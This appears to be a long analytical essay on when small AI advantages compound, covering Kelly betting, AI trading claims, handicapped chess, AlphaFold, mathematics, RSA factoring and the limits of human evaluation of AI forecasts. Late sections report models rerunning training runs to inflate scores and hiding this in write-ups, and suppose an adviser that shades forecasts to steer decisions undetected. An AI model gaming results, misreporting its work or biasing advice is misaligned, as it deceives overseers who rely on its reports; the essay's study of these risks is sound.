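In the median case the bettor wins 5,100 of 10,000 bets, and wealth grows by a factor of 1.02⁵¹⁰⁰ × 0.98⁴⁹⁰⁰, or about 7.4. But the bettor has about a 16% chance of ending with less than the starting sum, and about the same chance of ending with more than 55 times that sum.

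Staking too much is worse than staking too little:

| Share of wealth staked each time | Median wealth after 10,000 bets (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 |
| 2% | 7.4 |
| 4% | 1.0 |
| 6% | 0.002 |

A bettor who wins 51% of the time but believes the figure is 52% would stake 4% of their money and typically gain nothing. One who believes it is 53% would stake 6% and lose almost everything, despite having a real advantage. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) found in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that the Kelly rule did particularly badly with AI forecasts because it treats the forecaster's probabilities as exactly right.

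The Kelly rule, when it works, turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in wealth. At prices near 50%, each bet increases the logarithm of the bettor's wealth by about twice their advantage in Brier score. Scott Alexander's lowest estimate was that AI could improve on the Brier score of a market at 50% by 0.02. Over 100 independent bets, that advantage would multiply a Kelly bettor's median wealth about 50-fold if the market never reacted.

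### Poker and chess

Poker is a good test because luck decides most individual hands. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit poker against four leading professionals. It finished ahead by about $1.77 million in chips, or nearly $15 a hand in a game where the big blind, the larger compulsory bet, was $100.

If the result of a hand typically varies by 15 big blinds, the program would have had only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 hands, similar to the bettor's chance. The professionals could therefore have won many short sessions without being the better players. Over the whole match, the program's lead was more than three standard deviations.

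Chess involves far less luck, so the better player needs fewer games to come out ahead. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that a program winning 94% of its games would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A player who wins 51% of games would win only about 52% of such matches, so playing five games barely increases a very small advantage.

### What AI traders say they earned

Prediction markets let forecasters make many bets quickly. On Kalshi, an American exchange for betting on events, a contract that costs 40 cents pays $1 if the event happens. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported a founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, identifies the trader as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, and says that Summer made roughly $1.9 million before the company existed. Agarwal led the first round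 of investment in Preseen, so he has an interest in its reputation.

A trader who could bet often enough would need only a small advantage to make a gain of this size. Growing $35 to $1.9 million means multiplying it about 54,000 times, which a Kelly bettor could typically do by winning about 52.5% of 300 independent even-money bets a week for 30 weeks. But the last stakes would be about $95,000 each, and Astral Codex Ten notes that people can often put only a few thousand dollars into a mispriced market before the price corrects. With stakes capped at $3,000, the same bets would typically produce only about $500,000. If the report is accurate, the AI probably had a larger advantage or found markets that could take larger bets.

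The founder told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%. The company's own account, *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, describes a paper portfolio, which consists of imaginary trades at real prices. On 5 August 2025 its AI forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The portfolio bought the shares that looked most undervalued and bet against the most overvalued. By May 2026 it was beating the market at a rate of 21% a year after adjusting for risk. A portfolio chosen in advance would rarely do this well by luck. But paper trades don't move prices, all the positions came from forecasts made at one time, and companies have little reason to publicise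 portfolios that lose.

None of these accounts cites an independent audit. The best-documented trading record comes from *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six leading general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and checked their balances against the exchange's after every round of trading. The models lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. They lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time and could search for promising markets instead of choosing from a fixed list. Summer used a specialised system, so these results don't contradict his, but they show that a strong language model won't necessarily make money if left to trade by itself.

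Even a verified profit might come from inside information rather than forecasting skill. Someone who has read a president's speech in advance, for example, can bet on what he will say without being good at prediction. In an article on insider trading, Fortune (2026) describes a study by law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir of prediction-market bets that won nearly 70% of the time and made an estimated $143 million.

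### Why accuracy and profit can part

FutureSearch also plans to test its forecasts by trading on them. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* argues that a profitable portfolio would be strong evidence that the forecasts are useful, and that a losing one would mean the forecaster adds nothing. Gu and colleagues show that both inferences can fail.

Suppose the market price is q, the forecaster's probability is p and the true probability is t. If the forecaster buys 2(p − q) contracts, or sells them when this is negative, and the purchase doesn't move the price, the expected profit is

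2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last term is never negative, so this way of betting makes money on average whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the market. It can also make money on average when the forecaster is less accurate. If the price is 50%, the true probability is 60% and the forecast is 90%, the forecast is much too high, but the bet is on the right side and has an expected profit of 0.08.

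Gu and colleagues simulated bets based on 94,453 past forecasts by 18 models. Claude Fable 5 was only slightly more accurate than the market but earned 29% on the money staked. One version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market and still earned about 17%. The simulation assumed that the bets did not affect prices.

They then gave an AI trader $200 of real money on Kalshi, where it had to pay fees and accept the prices on offer. After 26 days it had $360.67, a gain of 80%, although it won only 50.9% of the time. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so a few large wins produced much of the gain. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, and they say the trial was too small to establish a reliable trading advantage.

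Bet sizes can matter as much as the forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) applied several betting policies to one set of AI forecasts. Betting the same amount each time lost 10.7%. Betting more when the AI disagreed more with the market, as Gu and colleagues recommend for accurate forecasters, lost 55.5%. A more selective policy that also varied bet sizes gained 15.9%, but on only 42 trades.

### What stops an advantage from growing

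The 98% in the first table is correct only if the bets are independent. If the results of every two bets had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation after 10,000 bets would rise from 100 units to about 1,000. The bettor would then be about as likely to be ahead as after 100 independent bets. Even a thousand bets on different companies can be correlated, because their results may all depend heavily on interest rates or on demand for computer chips.

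Professional investors had this problem in 2026. *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026), citing Goldman Sachs data, reports that on three days that year, three types of hedge fund with different methods each lost more than 0.8%. This had not happened between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. The October fall came as funds sold AI-related shares that many of them held.

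Trading also uses up the advantage. A bettor who knows that a contract at 50 cents is worth 51 will push the price up by buying it, and at 51 cents there is nothing left to gain. This limits how much money a strategy can use. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that Numerai, an AI hedge fund managing more than $900 million, plans to restrict new investment. Funds often do this when they expect larger trades to reduce their returns.

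A trader's winnings also come from other traders' losses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) finds that most users end up betting against professionals. If those users leave or get AI advice, the professionals' profits shrink. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) points out that improving every AI trader in a market gives none of them an informational advantage over the rest. This supports Narayanan's doubt that an AI could stay superhuman at business when its rivals have the same AI, but parity among AIs doesn't help a person who trades without one.

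A study summarised in Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* found that the returns of funds using machine learning were statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months. A single month is too short to reveal a small advantage, but the study found no significant risk-adjusted gain either. The funds did beat those run by people, because they traded less and so had lower trading costs.

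Repetition increases risks as well as gains, so a small average advantage is worth having only if no single mistake can wipe out the bettor's money. Suppose the bettor's method has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each bet of losing everything, perhaps through a software fault. The bettor has about a 90% chance of avoiding that loss over 100 bets, but only about a one-in-22,000 chance over 10,000 bets.

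### A trading desk and a decision to go to war

A trading desk meets most of the conditions for a small advantage to grow. It can make thousands of bets, limit each to a small share of its money, learn the results quickly and stop if it keeps losing. A government deciding whether to go to war meets almost none of them. It may face such a decision only a few times in a generation, it can't limit the risk to a small share of what it has, and the enemy is trying to make its forecast wrong. A leader who judges 51% of these decisions correctly has about a 52% chance of getting at least three of five right, the same as the chess player's chance of winning a five-game match.

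Better judgment is still valuable in a one-time decision. If a disastrous war would kill 100,000 people, advice that lowers its probability by one percentage point saves 1,000 lives on average. But nobody could tell from the outcome whether the advice had helped, and the advantage would not build up into near-certain success.

Most decisions fall somewhere between trading and going to war. Card-fraud checks, small loans, insurance prices and delivery routes resemble trading, because organisations make these decisions in large numbers and can absorb individual mistakes. Lenders still have to watch for recessions, which make many borrowers default at once. Mergers, constitutional reforms and the first response to a new epidemic are more like going to war.

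In medicine, how much a small advantage matters depends on the number of patients. A treatment that raises survival from 90% to 91% hardly changes one patient's prospects, and a doctor with 50 such patients would probably not notice the difference. Over 10,000 patients, it saves about 100 lives.

Fighting a war also involves thousands of repeated decisions about supplies, repairs, interceptions and targets. An AI system might have no useful advantage in judging whether a country should fight, but still give its side a large advantage in the fighting. Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-range plans, but their argument doesn't cover advantages that accumulate from many short tasks.

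### Speed and copies

A person who makes five bets a day needs about five and a half years to make 10,000. A thousand copies of an AI system working at the same pace could do so in two days, if they could find enough different bets. FutureSearch says its system scans about 3,500 events on Kalshi and spends about 60 cents researching and forecasting each question it selects. At that cost, a 2% advantage pays for the research on any stake above $30. A person whose research costs $50 a question would need to stake $2,500 to break even with the same advantage. An AI system can therefore profit from many small errors that people notice but can't afford to pursue.

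Copies add less when they share the same faults. If a thousand copies all misread a central bank's intentions, they all lose at once, and the thousand bets behave like one. More copies also don't create more elections to bet on. FutureSearch's system rejects markets where insiders or specialist traders probably know more, and markets that will settle within ten days, so it runs out of suitable bets well before it runs out of computing power.

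Persuasion offers many more opportunities, because a system can talk to millions of people at once. If it wins one more vote per 100 conversations than a human canvasser would, a million conversations bring 10,000 extra votes, enough to decide a close election. Fraud can succeed with even less consistency, because the fraudster loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Limits on how many messages a system can send or accounts it can open would reduce this advantage even if the system remained just as good at each attempt.

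## Where AI has left people far behind

It takes thousands of bets to show that an AI system that wins 51% of them is better than chance, whereas one game of chess is usually enough to show that a modern program is better than its human opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception, while Reeves expects most fields to become like it. The features shared by the fields where AI is far ahead can help us judge between these views.

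### Chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated D points above an opponent expects to score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points is worth an average score of 64%. According to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026), Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, had a rating of 2840 in March 2026. A month earlier, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, listed the chess program Stockfish 18 at 3612. If both numbers were on the same scale, Carlsen would score about one point in 86 games.

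Human and program ratings aren't quite on the same scale, because testers rate programs by their games against other programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another. The website Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) uses the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, on the grounds that no realistic human scale exists for programs this strong. A time handicap gives a more direct comparison. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary desktop processor, would be an even match for the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

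Human partners no longer improve a chess program's play, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2018 the same was true in Go. The self-taught AlphaZero got this far ahead mainly by doing what good players do, with fewer mistakes. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can also see the point of most of its moves.

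Chess has a finite number of possible positions, and its rules stop a game from going on for ever, so a perfect way to play exists, although nobody has found it. Testers often have two programs play the same opening twice, swapping sides after the first game. A perfect player could never lose such a pair overall, because it would get at least the best possible result from each side. Stockfish 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against version 18, according to Stockfish's September 2026 announcement. Each version lost some pairs, so neither plays perfectly. The new version gained up to 44 points, which means scoring about 56% against the old one. Programs are still improving 29 years after one first beat the world champion.

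### Playing without a queen

A more skilled player can still lose to an opponent with more resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* illustrates this with chess. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points, and calculates that without its queen, AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it. By the Elo formula, the grandmaster would score 99.7% of the points.

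Volunteers have since tested the idea with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They adapted it to play with pieces missing, and by December 2025 it had played more than a million of these games online.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest, grandmaster rated 2532 | 3 minutes | Won 3–1 |
| Queen | Hikaru Nakamura, world number two | Very short ("bullet") | Drew the match |
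| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at fast chess | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 club players and masters, 31 games | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes a post about the match against Ehlvest by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives the Nakamura results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers an open challenge in which masters and grandmasters played hundreds of games, and only Xiong finished with more wins than losses. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the November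 2025 event where the long games were played.

The claim about the missing queen is wrong at fast speeds. Kaufman once estimated that a person needs a rating of about 2350 to break even against Leela without its queen in games of around five minutes, and about 2550 with one minute each and an extra second per move. With one minute each and no added time, he thought only Nakamura might break even.

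More time to think helps people a great deal. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, then 78, wrote that he generally lost to the queenless program in fast games and generally won when he had longer. By a rough measure, Leela without a rook played at a rating of 2909 in fast games against leading grandmasters, but at about 2321 in long games, a difference of nearly 600 points. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games, a person with an extra rook needs a rating of about 2400 to break even against Leela, and a person with an extra knight needs about 2600. Kaufman values a queen at twice a rook, so a grandmaster with 90 minutes would probably beat a queenless Leela regularly. No one seems to have published a match under those conditions.

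These matches support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is a large part of the machine's advantage in chess. But needing less time on the clock can't explain all of that advantage, because people with 90 minutes and an extra rook still lost more games than they won against Leela, which moved at the pace of a five-minute game. People won the long rook games only when they played at 97% accuracy or better, as judged by another program.

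The calculation went wrong because it treated the queen as worth the same number of points to every player. An extra piece is worth less to a player who has no time to work out how to use it. Leela's developers also trained it for handicap games, using between 100,000 and 500,000 practice games, typically against programs that imitate human play. Leela learned to avoid exchanging pieces and to keep positions complicated until its opponent made a mistake. A general or a chief executive who started with few resources could not practice this way.

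Most of the million games were casual, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that statistics from such games make Leela look stronger than it is. The Jerusalem players were competing for prize money, so their results are better evidence, though they played only 31 rook games.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. For decades, researchers tried to predict the shape from the order. *AI is Not Normal Technology* puts the accuracy of these predictions at about 40% before AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, and about 90% with it.

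These figures roughly match scores in CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A score of 100 means every part of the predicted shape is very close to its measured position. The lower figure is for the hardest proteins, those unlike any whose shape was known. AlphaFold scored 87 on such proteins in 2020.

The human competitors were teams of specialists who wrote their own software, so the plateau at 40 showed only the limit of the methods they had designed. Most of the error that remained after decades of expert work turned out to be reducible. AlphaFold had access to much the same public data as the specialists. The contest was therefore close to the test that would settle the argument about forecasting, in which a machine and a trained team work from the same information.

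AlphaFold is now near the ceiling on predicting the shape of a single protein. Laboratory measurements contain errors too, and the contest's organisers have informally treated scores of around 90 as comparable with experiments. This leaves much less room for improvement than there once was, whereas chess programs may still be far from perfect play. Predicting how proteins move, or how they behave inside a living cell, is a different task with its own limits.

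### Mathematics

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. When it launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch AI then said that Tier 4 could no longer distinguish between the best models.

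This compares AI systems with earlier ones, so it measures the speed of progress rather than a lead over people. Test scores also stop at 100%, so a mathematician who could solve every problem in Tier 4 would score the same as one who could also solve problems a hundred times harder.

A famous unsolved problem is a better way to compare AI with people, because many of the best mathematicians have already tried to solve it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians worked on this rule, the Riemann hypothesis, for 167 years before a proof succeeded, with the help of AI, in November 2026. The only obstacle was the difficulty of finding the argument, since the problem involved no missing data and no chance.

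People helped produce the proof, so it doesn't measure what AI can do alone, but it does show that people without AI had been well short of what was possible. The proof is hard to explain by AI simply working faster, because mathematicians had more than 150 years to work on the problem. Speed may still have helped by letting AI try more approaches, since a system that can try thousands in a week might get through more than all those mathematicians did.

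### Factoring large numbers

Some of the encryption that protects websites and bank transfers relies on RSA, which is secure only if nobody can split a very large number into the two primes that produced it. Anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying the primes. Researchers track progress in factoring with public challenge numbers, and in 2020 the record reached 829 bits, or about 250 decimal digits.

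In September 2026, AI agents helped break the factoring record twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number with an AI coding agent called Devin. Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, and Lu and Weis used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

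Factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number, according to the standard formula for the fastest known method on ordinary computers. The agents did it through programming, without a new theory of factoring. The old record may also have lasted partly because few people with enough computing power tried to break it. The new record is therefore better evidence that AI can do difficult engineering quickly than that it understands factoring better than specialists do.

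Many older systems use 1024-bit keys, which by the same formula take about 30 times as much work to break as 896-bit keys. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

### Does computational difficulty protect people?

Factoring shows why some computer scientists expect diminishing returns even in fields with no randomness. Making the number to be factored 8% longer made the problem seven times harder. In 2018 Edward Felten made a similar argument about chess on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. For more than 30 years, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially and their methods improved about as fast, but their Elo ratings rose in roughly a straight line.

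Felten was answering the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, and those design better ones still. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own level, it would grow exponentially. But if designing machines is like chess, and the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of that level, intelligence after a time T would grow roughly as T log T. Between year 100 and year 1,000 it would increase about 15-fold, not much more than the tenfold increase of linear growth. Felten argues that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design wouldn't work this way, though he doesn't claim that it must.

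Felten's conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten. A program that gained 50 points a year for 30 years would multiply that ratio by about 5,600. Steady progress on the Elo scale therefore means that an opponent's chances of beating the program shrink exponentially.

Felten's argument also concerns how fast machines improve, not where they stop. The machines' ratings passed the human champion's and kept rising at the same steady rate. Returns on computing can therefore diminish throughout, even if people are far below the limit of possible performance.

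*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, answers a broader version of the argument. It mainly responds to the writer Ramez Naam and the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who point out that many important problems quickly become intractable as they grow. Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the system could copy itself to produce one that is equally intelligent.

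Gwern objects more generally that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through a list of cities faces the travelling salesman problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Yet researchers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

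Two parties can also face the same mathematical difficulty and perform very differently. Theory describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, not how fast anyone does each step. The graphics processors in the factoring records, for example, made the same kind of calculation faster without making it any easier in theory. Gwern adds that brains seem to have diminishing returns too. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and may not be 113 times as clever, but the difference was enough to give people control of the planet.

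Cryptography is the hardest case for Gwern's reply, because cryptographers choose problems that are difficult in typical instances as well as in the worst ones. A better mind may find no shortcut to solving them. But Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency often got around strong encryption by intercepting computers in the post, exploiting faulty software or stealing keys. An AI system that was good at finding software faults could do some of this too.

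The reply doesn't show that every hard problem has a usable shortcut. Naam had used protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of proteins that living things make, which resemble one another because they evolved from common ancestors. That was enough for most of what biologists wanted, though it didn't solve the problem in general. Finding out whether another field has similar regularities requires studying that field, because they can't be deduced from the theory of computation.

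### The meaning of "effectively unbounded"

People sometimes call fields such as chess and mathematics effectively unbounded. This is reasonable if it means that nobody knows of a ceiling near the human level, but not that there is no ceiling at all. In chess, the ceiling is perfect play. In mathematics, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Some proofs may also be too long for any physical computer to write down. Neither of these limits on mathematics explains why people failed for so long to prove the Riemann hypothesis, since they were able to find a proof with AI.

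Whether a field can be called effectively unbounded also depends on what people know at the time. In 2015 nobody had identified or ruled out a ceiling near the level of the best protein predictions. Strong evidence against one came only when AlphaFold passed that level. Calling a field effectively unbounded while AI is still level with people, as in forecasting, would be a guess.

Even where the ceiling on skill is very high, further gains may bring little benefit. Taken at face value, chess ratings imply that a program 500 points stronger than Stockfish 18 would score about 99.9% against Carlsen, compared with Stockfish's 98.8%. The stronger program could win more often against other programs, but it would do barely better than Stockfish against people.

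### What these fields share

Chess, mathematics and factoring have little or no randomness, and their results are usually quick to check. A mathematical proof can take specialists months to read, but a computer can quickly check one written in a formal language. AI systems can also get plenty of practice in mathematics, as they can in chess, because they can attempt any number of problems whose answers a computer can check.

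Protein structure prediction does not fit this pattern well. Most of the proteins in the contest have a stable shape, so there is little randomness, but practice required slow laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century, often with months of work on each. Checking a new prediction took another experiment. AlphaFold could learn quickly only because thousands of biologists had already done these experiments and put their results in a public database.

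A system therefore needs enough reliable examples to learn from, which can come from a weekend of self-play or 50 years of publicly funded work. AI weather models also learned from records that other people had collected. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had far fewer examples and barely beat a simple model.

Low randomness and quick checking don't guarantee a large gap either. Tic-tac-toe has both and is easy to practice, but people already play it perfectly. AI can also get ahead in a noisy field, as it did against elite debaters. These features make a large lead more likely, but they are no substitute for measuring how far people are from the best possible performance.

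Some fields may now look resistant to AI only because no one has assembled a large set of examples. Hospitals and drug companies hold millions of patient records and trial results that they have never combined, and a system that learned from all of them might find patterns that no doctor has been able to notice. Elections are different, because no one can increase the number of past elections.

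## Whether a small gap makes human evaluation adequate

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control in fields like forecasting because they think AI will be at most slightly better than trained people there. This follows only if people who are nearly as good as an AI system can tell when its work is too poor to accept. Election forecasts lack a simple check like multiplying the factors of a large number, which anyone can do even if they are far worse than AI at finding the factors.

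### What a small gap guarantees

A small gap limits how much people lose by doing without the system. Suppose rain at an outdoor concert would cost the organiser $100,000, and moving indoors would cost $65,000. If the true chance of rain is 70%, staying outdoors costs $70,000 on average, so moving is the better choice. An organiser who thinks the chance is 60% will stay outdoors and lose an extra $5,000 on average. If moving cost less than $60,000 or more than $70,000, both estimates would lead to the same decision and the error would cost nothing. Averaged over every moving price from zero to $100,000, the error costs $500, or 0.5% of the $100,000 at stake.

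Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reports that superforecasters score 68.9 on ForecastBench's index and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. An organisation that distrusts an AI forecaster can therefore use its own people and lose little. The loss is greater where the gap is large. For example, a hospital that stopped using a system far better than its doctors would lose patients it could have saved.

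This guarantee applies only when people refuse the system's answers. A system can match people on average and still give a few terrible answers, or answer badly on purpose when it has something to gain. People who accept its answers can avoid the bad ones only if they notice them.

One way to evaluate an AI's advice is to demand reasons for it. Barak and Edelman expect an AI adviser to justify its advice by its effect on something an executive understands, such as market share. This works well when the measure responds quickly and little else affects it. But if market share falls, the adviser can blame a rival's new product, and it will sometimes be right. Harford observes that experts and language models are both good at giving plausible justifications, and he values scored forecasts because they test those justifications. The evaluator then has to rely on the adviser's record, which shows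 little until it is long.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose again that events have a true probability of 0.7, and that one forecaster says 0.7 and another says 0.6. The better forecaster's Brier score is only 0.01 lower on average. It is 0.07 lower when an event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't, so the standard deviation of the advantage across questions is about 0.092, nine times its average.

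Statisticians usually want a test that finds a difference between two equal forecasters only 5% of the time, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time. That requires an average advantage about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 0.092/√n after n independent questions. Solving for n gives

n = (2.8 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 660.

With the 340 questions that make the expected advantage twice its standard error, about half of all such contests would miss the difference.

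The number rises quickly as the error shrinks, because halving the error in the probability quarters the average advantage but only halves the noise.

| Error in the stated probability | Average cost in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 165 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 2,600 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 16,500 |

Real contests have far fewer than 660 questions. At about fifty questions a season, the Metaculus Cup would need 13 seasons to reach that number, and developers would have replaced the AI system several times by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the people in the top ten in spring 2026 were also there partway through the summer contest. The near-draw between bots and professionals in Metaculus's other tournaments is also consistent with a real lead for either side.

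If the forecasters' errors are honest, this hardly matters, since an error too small to detect is usually too small to do much harm. But the average of $500 depends on errors being unrelated to the decision, and a biased adviser can choose to err only when the error would change what people do. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and moving the concert costs $65,000. An AI system that has both figures can keep the concert outdoors by reporting a 60% chance.

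An auditor who compares such an adviser with an honest rival needs the same 660 questions. If the adviser shades every forecast in the same direction, a quicker test is to count how many of the events it rated at 60% happened. About 180 of these events are enough to tell a true rate of 70% from the stated 60%. But if the adviser shades only one in ten of these forecasts, its 60% events will happen 61% of the time, and the test needs about 19,000 of them. The auditor could do much better by guessing which subjects the adviser has a reason to be biased about and testing those separately.

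AI systems have already used noise to make poor work look good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training AI. Both struggled, and both reran nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their results. The best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, even if the method being tested does nothing.

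Transcripts of the models' work showed that both knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. A reader who saw only the final scores could not have known how many attempts produced them. Epoch AI's researchers found out by checking the work itself, which took expert time for every result.

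### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Even a patient auditor needs known outcomes to check forecasts against. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* that a question about events many years away takes many years to resolve, so forecasters get few chances to predict, check and improve. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. For example, expecting things to change more slowly than you think is useful over a few months but may be harmful over decades.

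Many decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first. For example, a government might want to know how crime would change if it cut police budgets. If the government doesn't cut them, nobody can score the forecast. If only a tenth of the conditions come true, an auditor who needs 660 scored forecasts has to collect 6,600.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at these questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is preparing a new test. Until the results are out, parity on ordinary questions is weak evidence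 of parity on conditional ones, which are the questions governments most need to answer.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. It may well be, because a bad economy could make the governing Republicans unpopular and then continue after the election. The forecast would be correct even if the Democrats' victory did no economic harm. A voter wants a causal forecast, which compares the economy under each election result with everything else held equal.

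AI might be able to construct one by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. People would also find it harder to check so many forecasts, since an evaluator could examine only a few of them.

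The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test how well AI makes causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they like, changing one decision to see what difference it makes, so they can check every conditional forecast. The real world is harder to predict than the game, but the experiment may show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones, though not whether particular advice about police budgets is sound.

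People and AI can agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement offers limited reassurance when no answer is available to check against. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by the end of November. A single surprise is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that human agreement was not an independent check.

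### When people improve on AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people saw an AI system's answer and then made the final decision. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

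When people alone did better than the AI alone, combining the two improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone did better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

The table shows five experiments. The bird and hotel-review figures come from that review, and the quiz is from *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial of 50 doctors, and *From Tool to Teammate* describes the trial of 70 clinicians.

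| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Quiz on law, medicine and grammar | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors | 74% | About 90% | 76% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |

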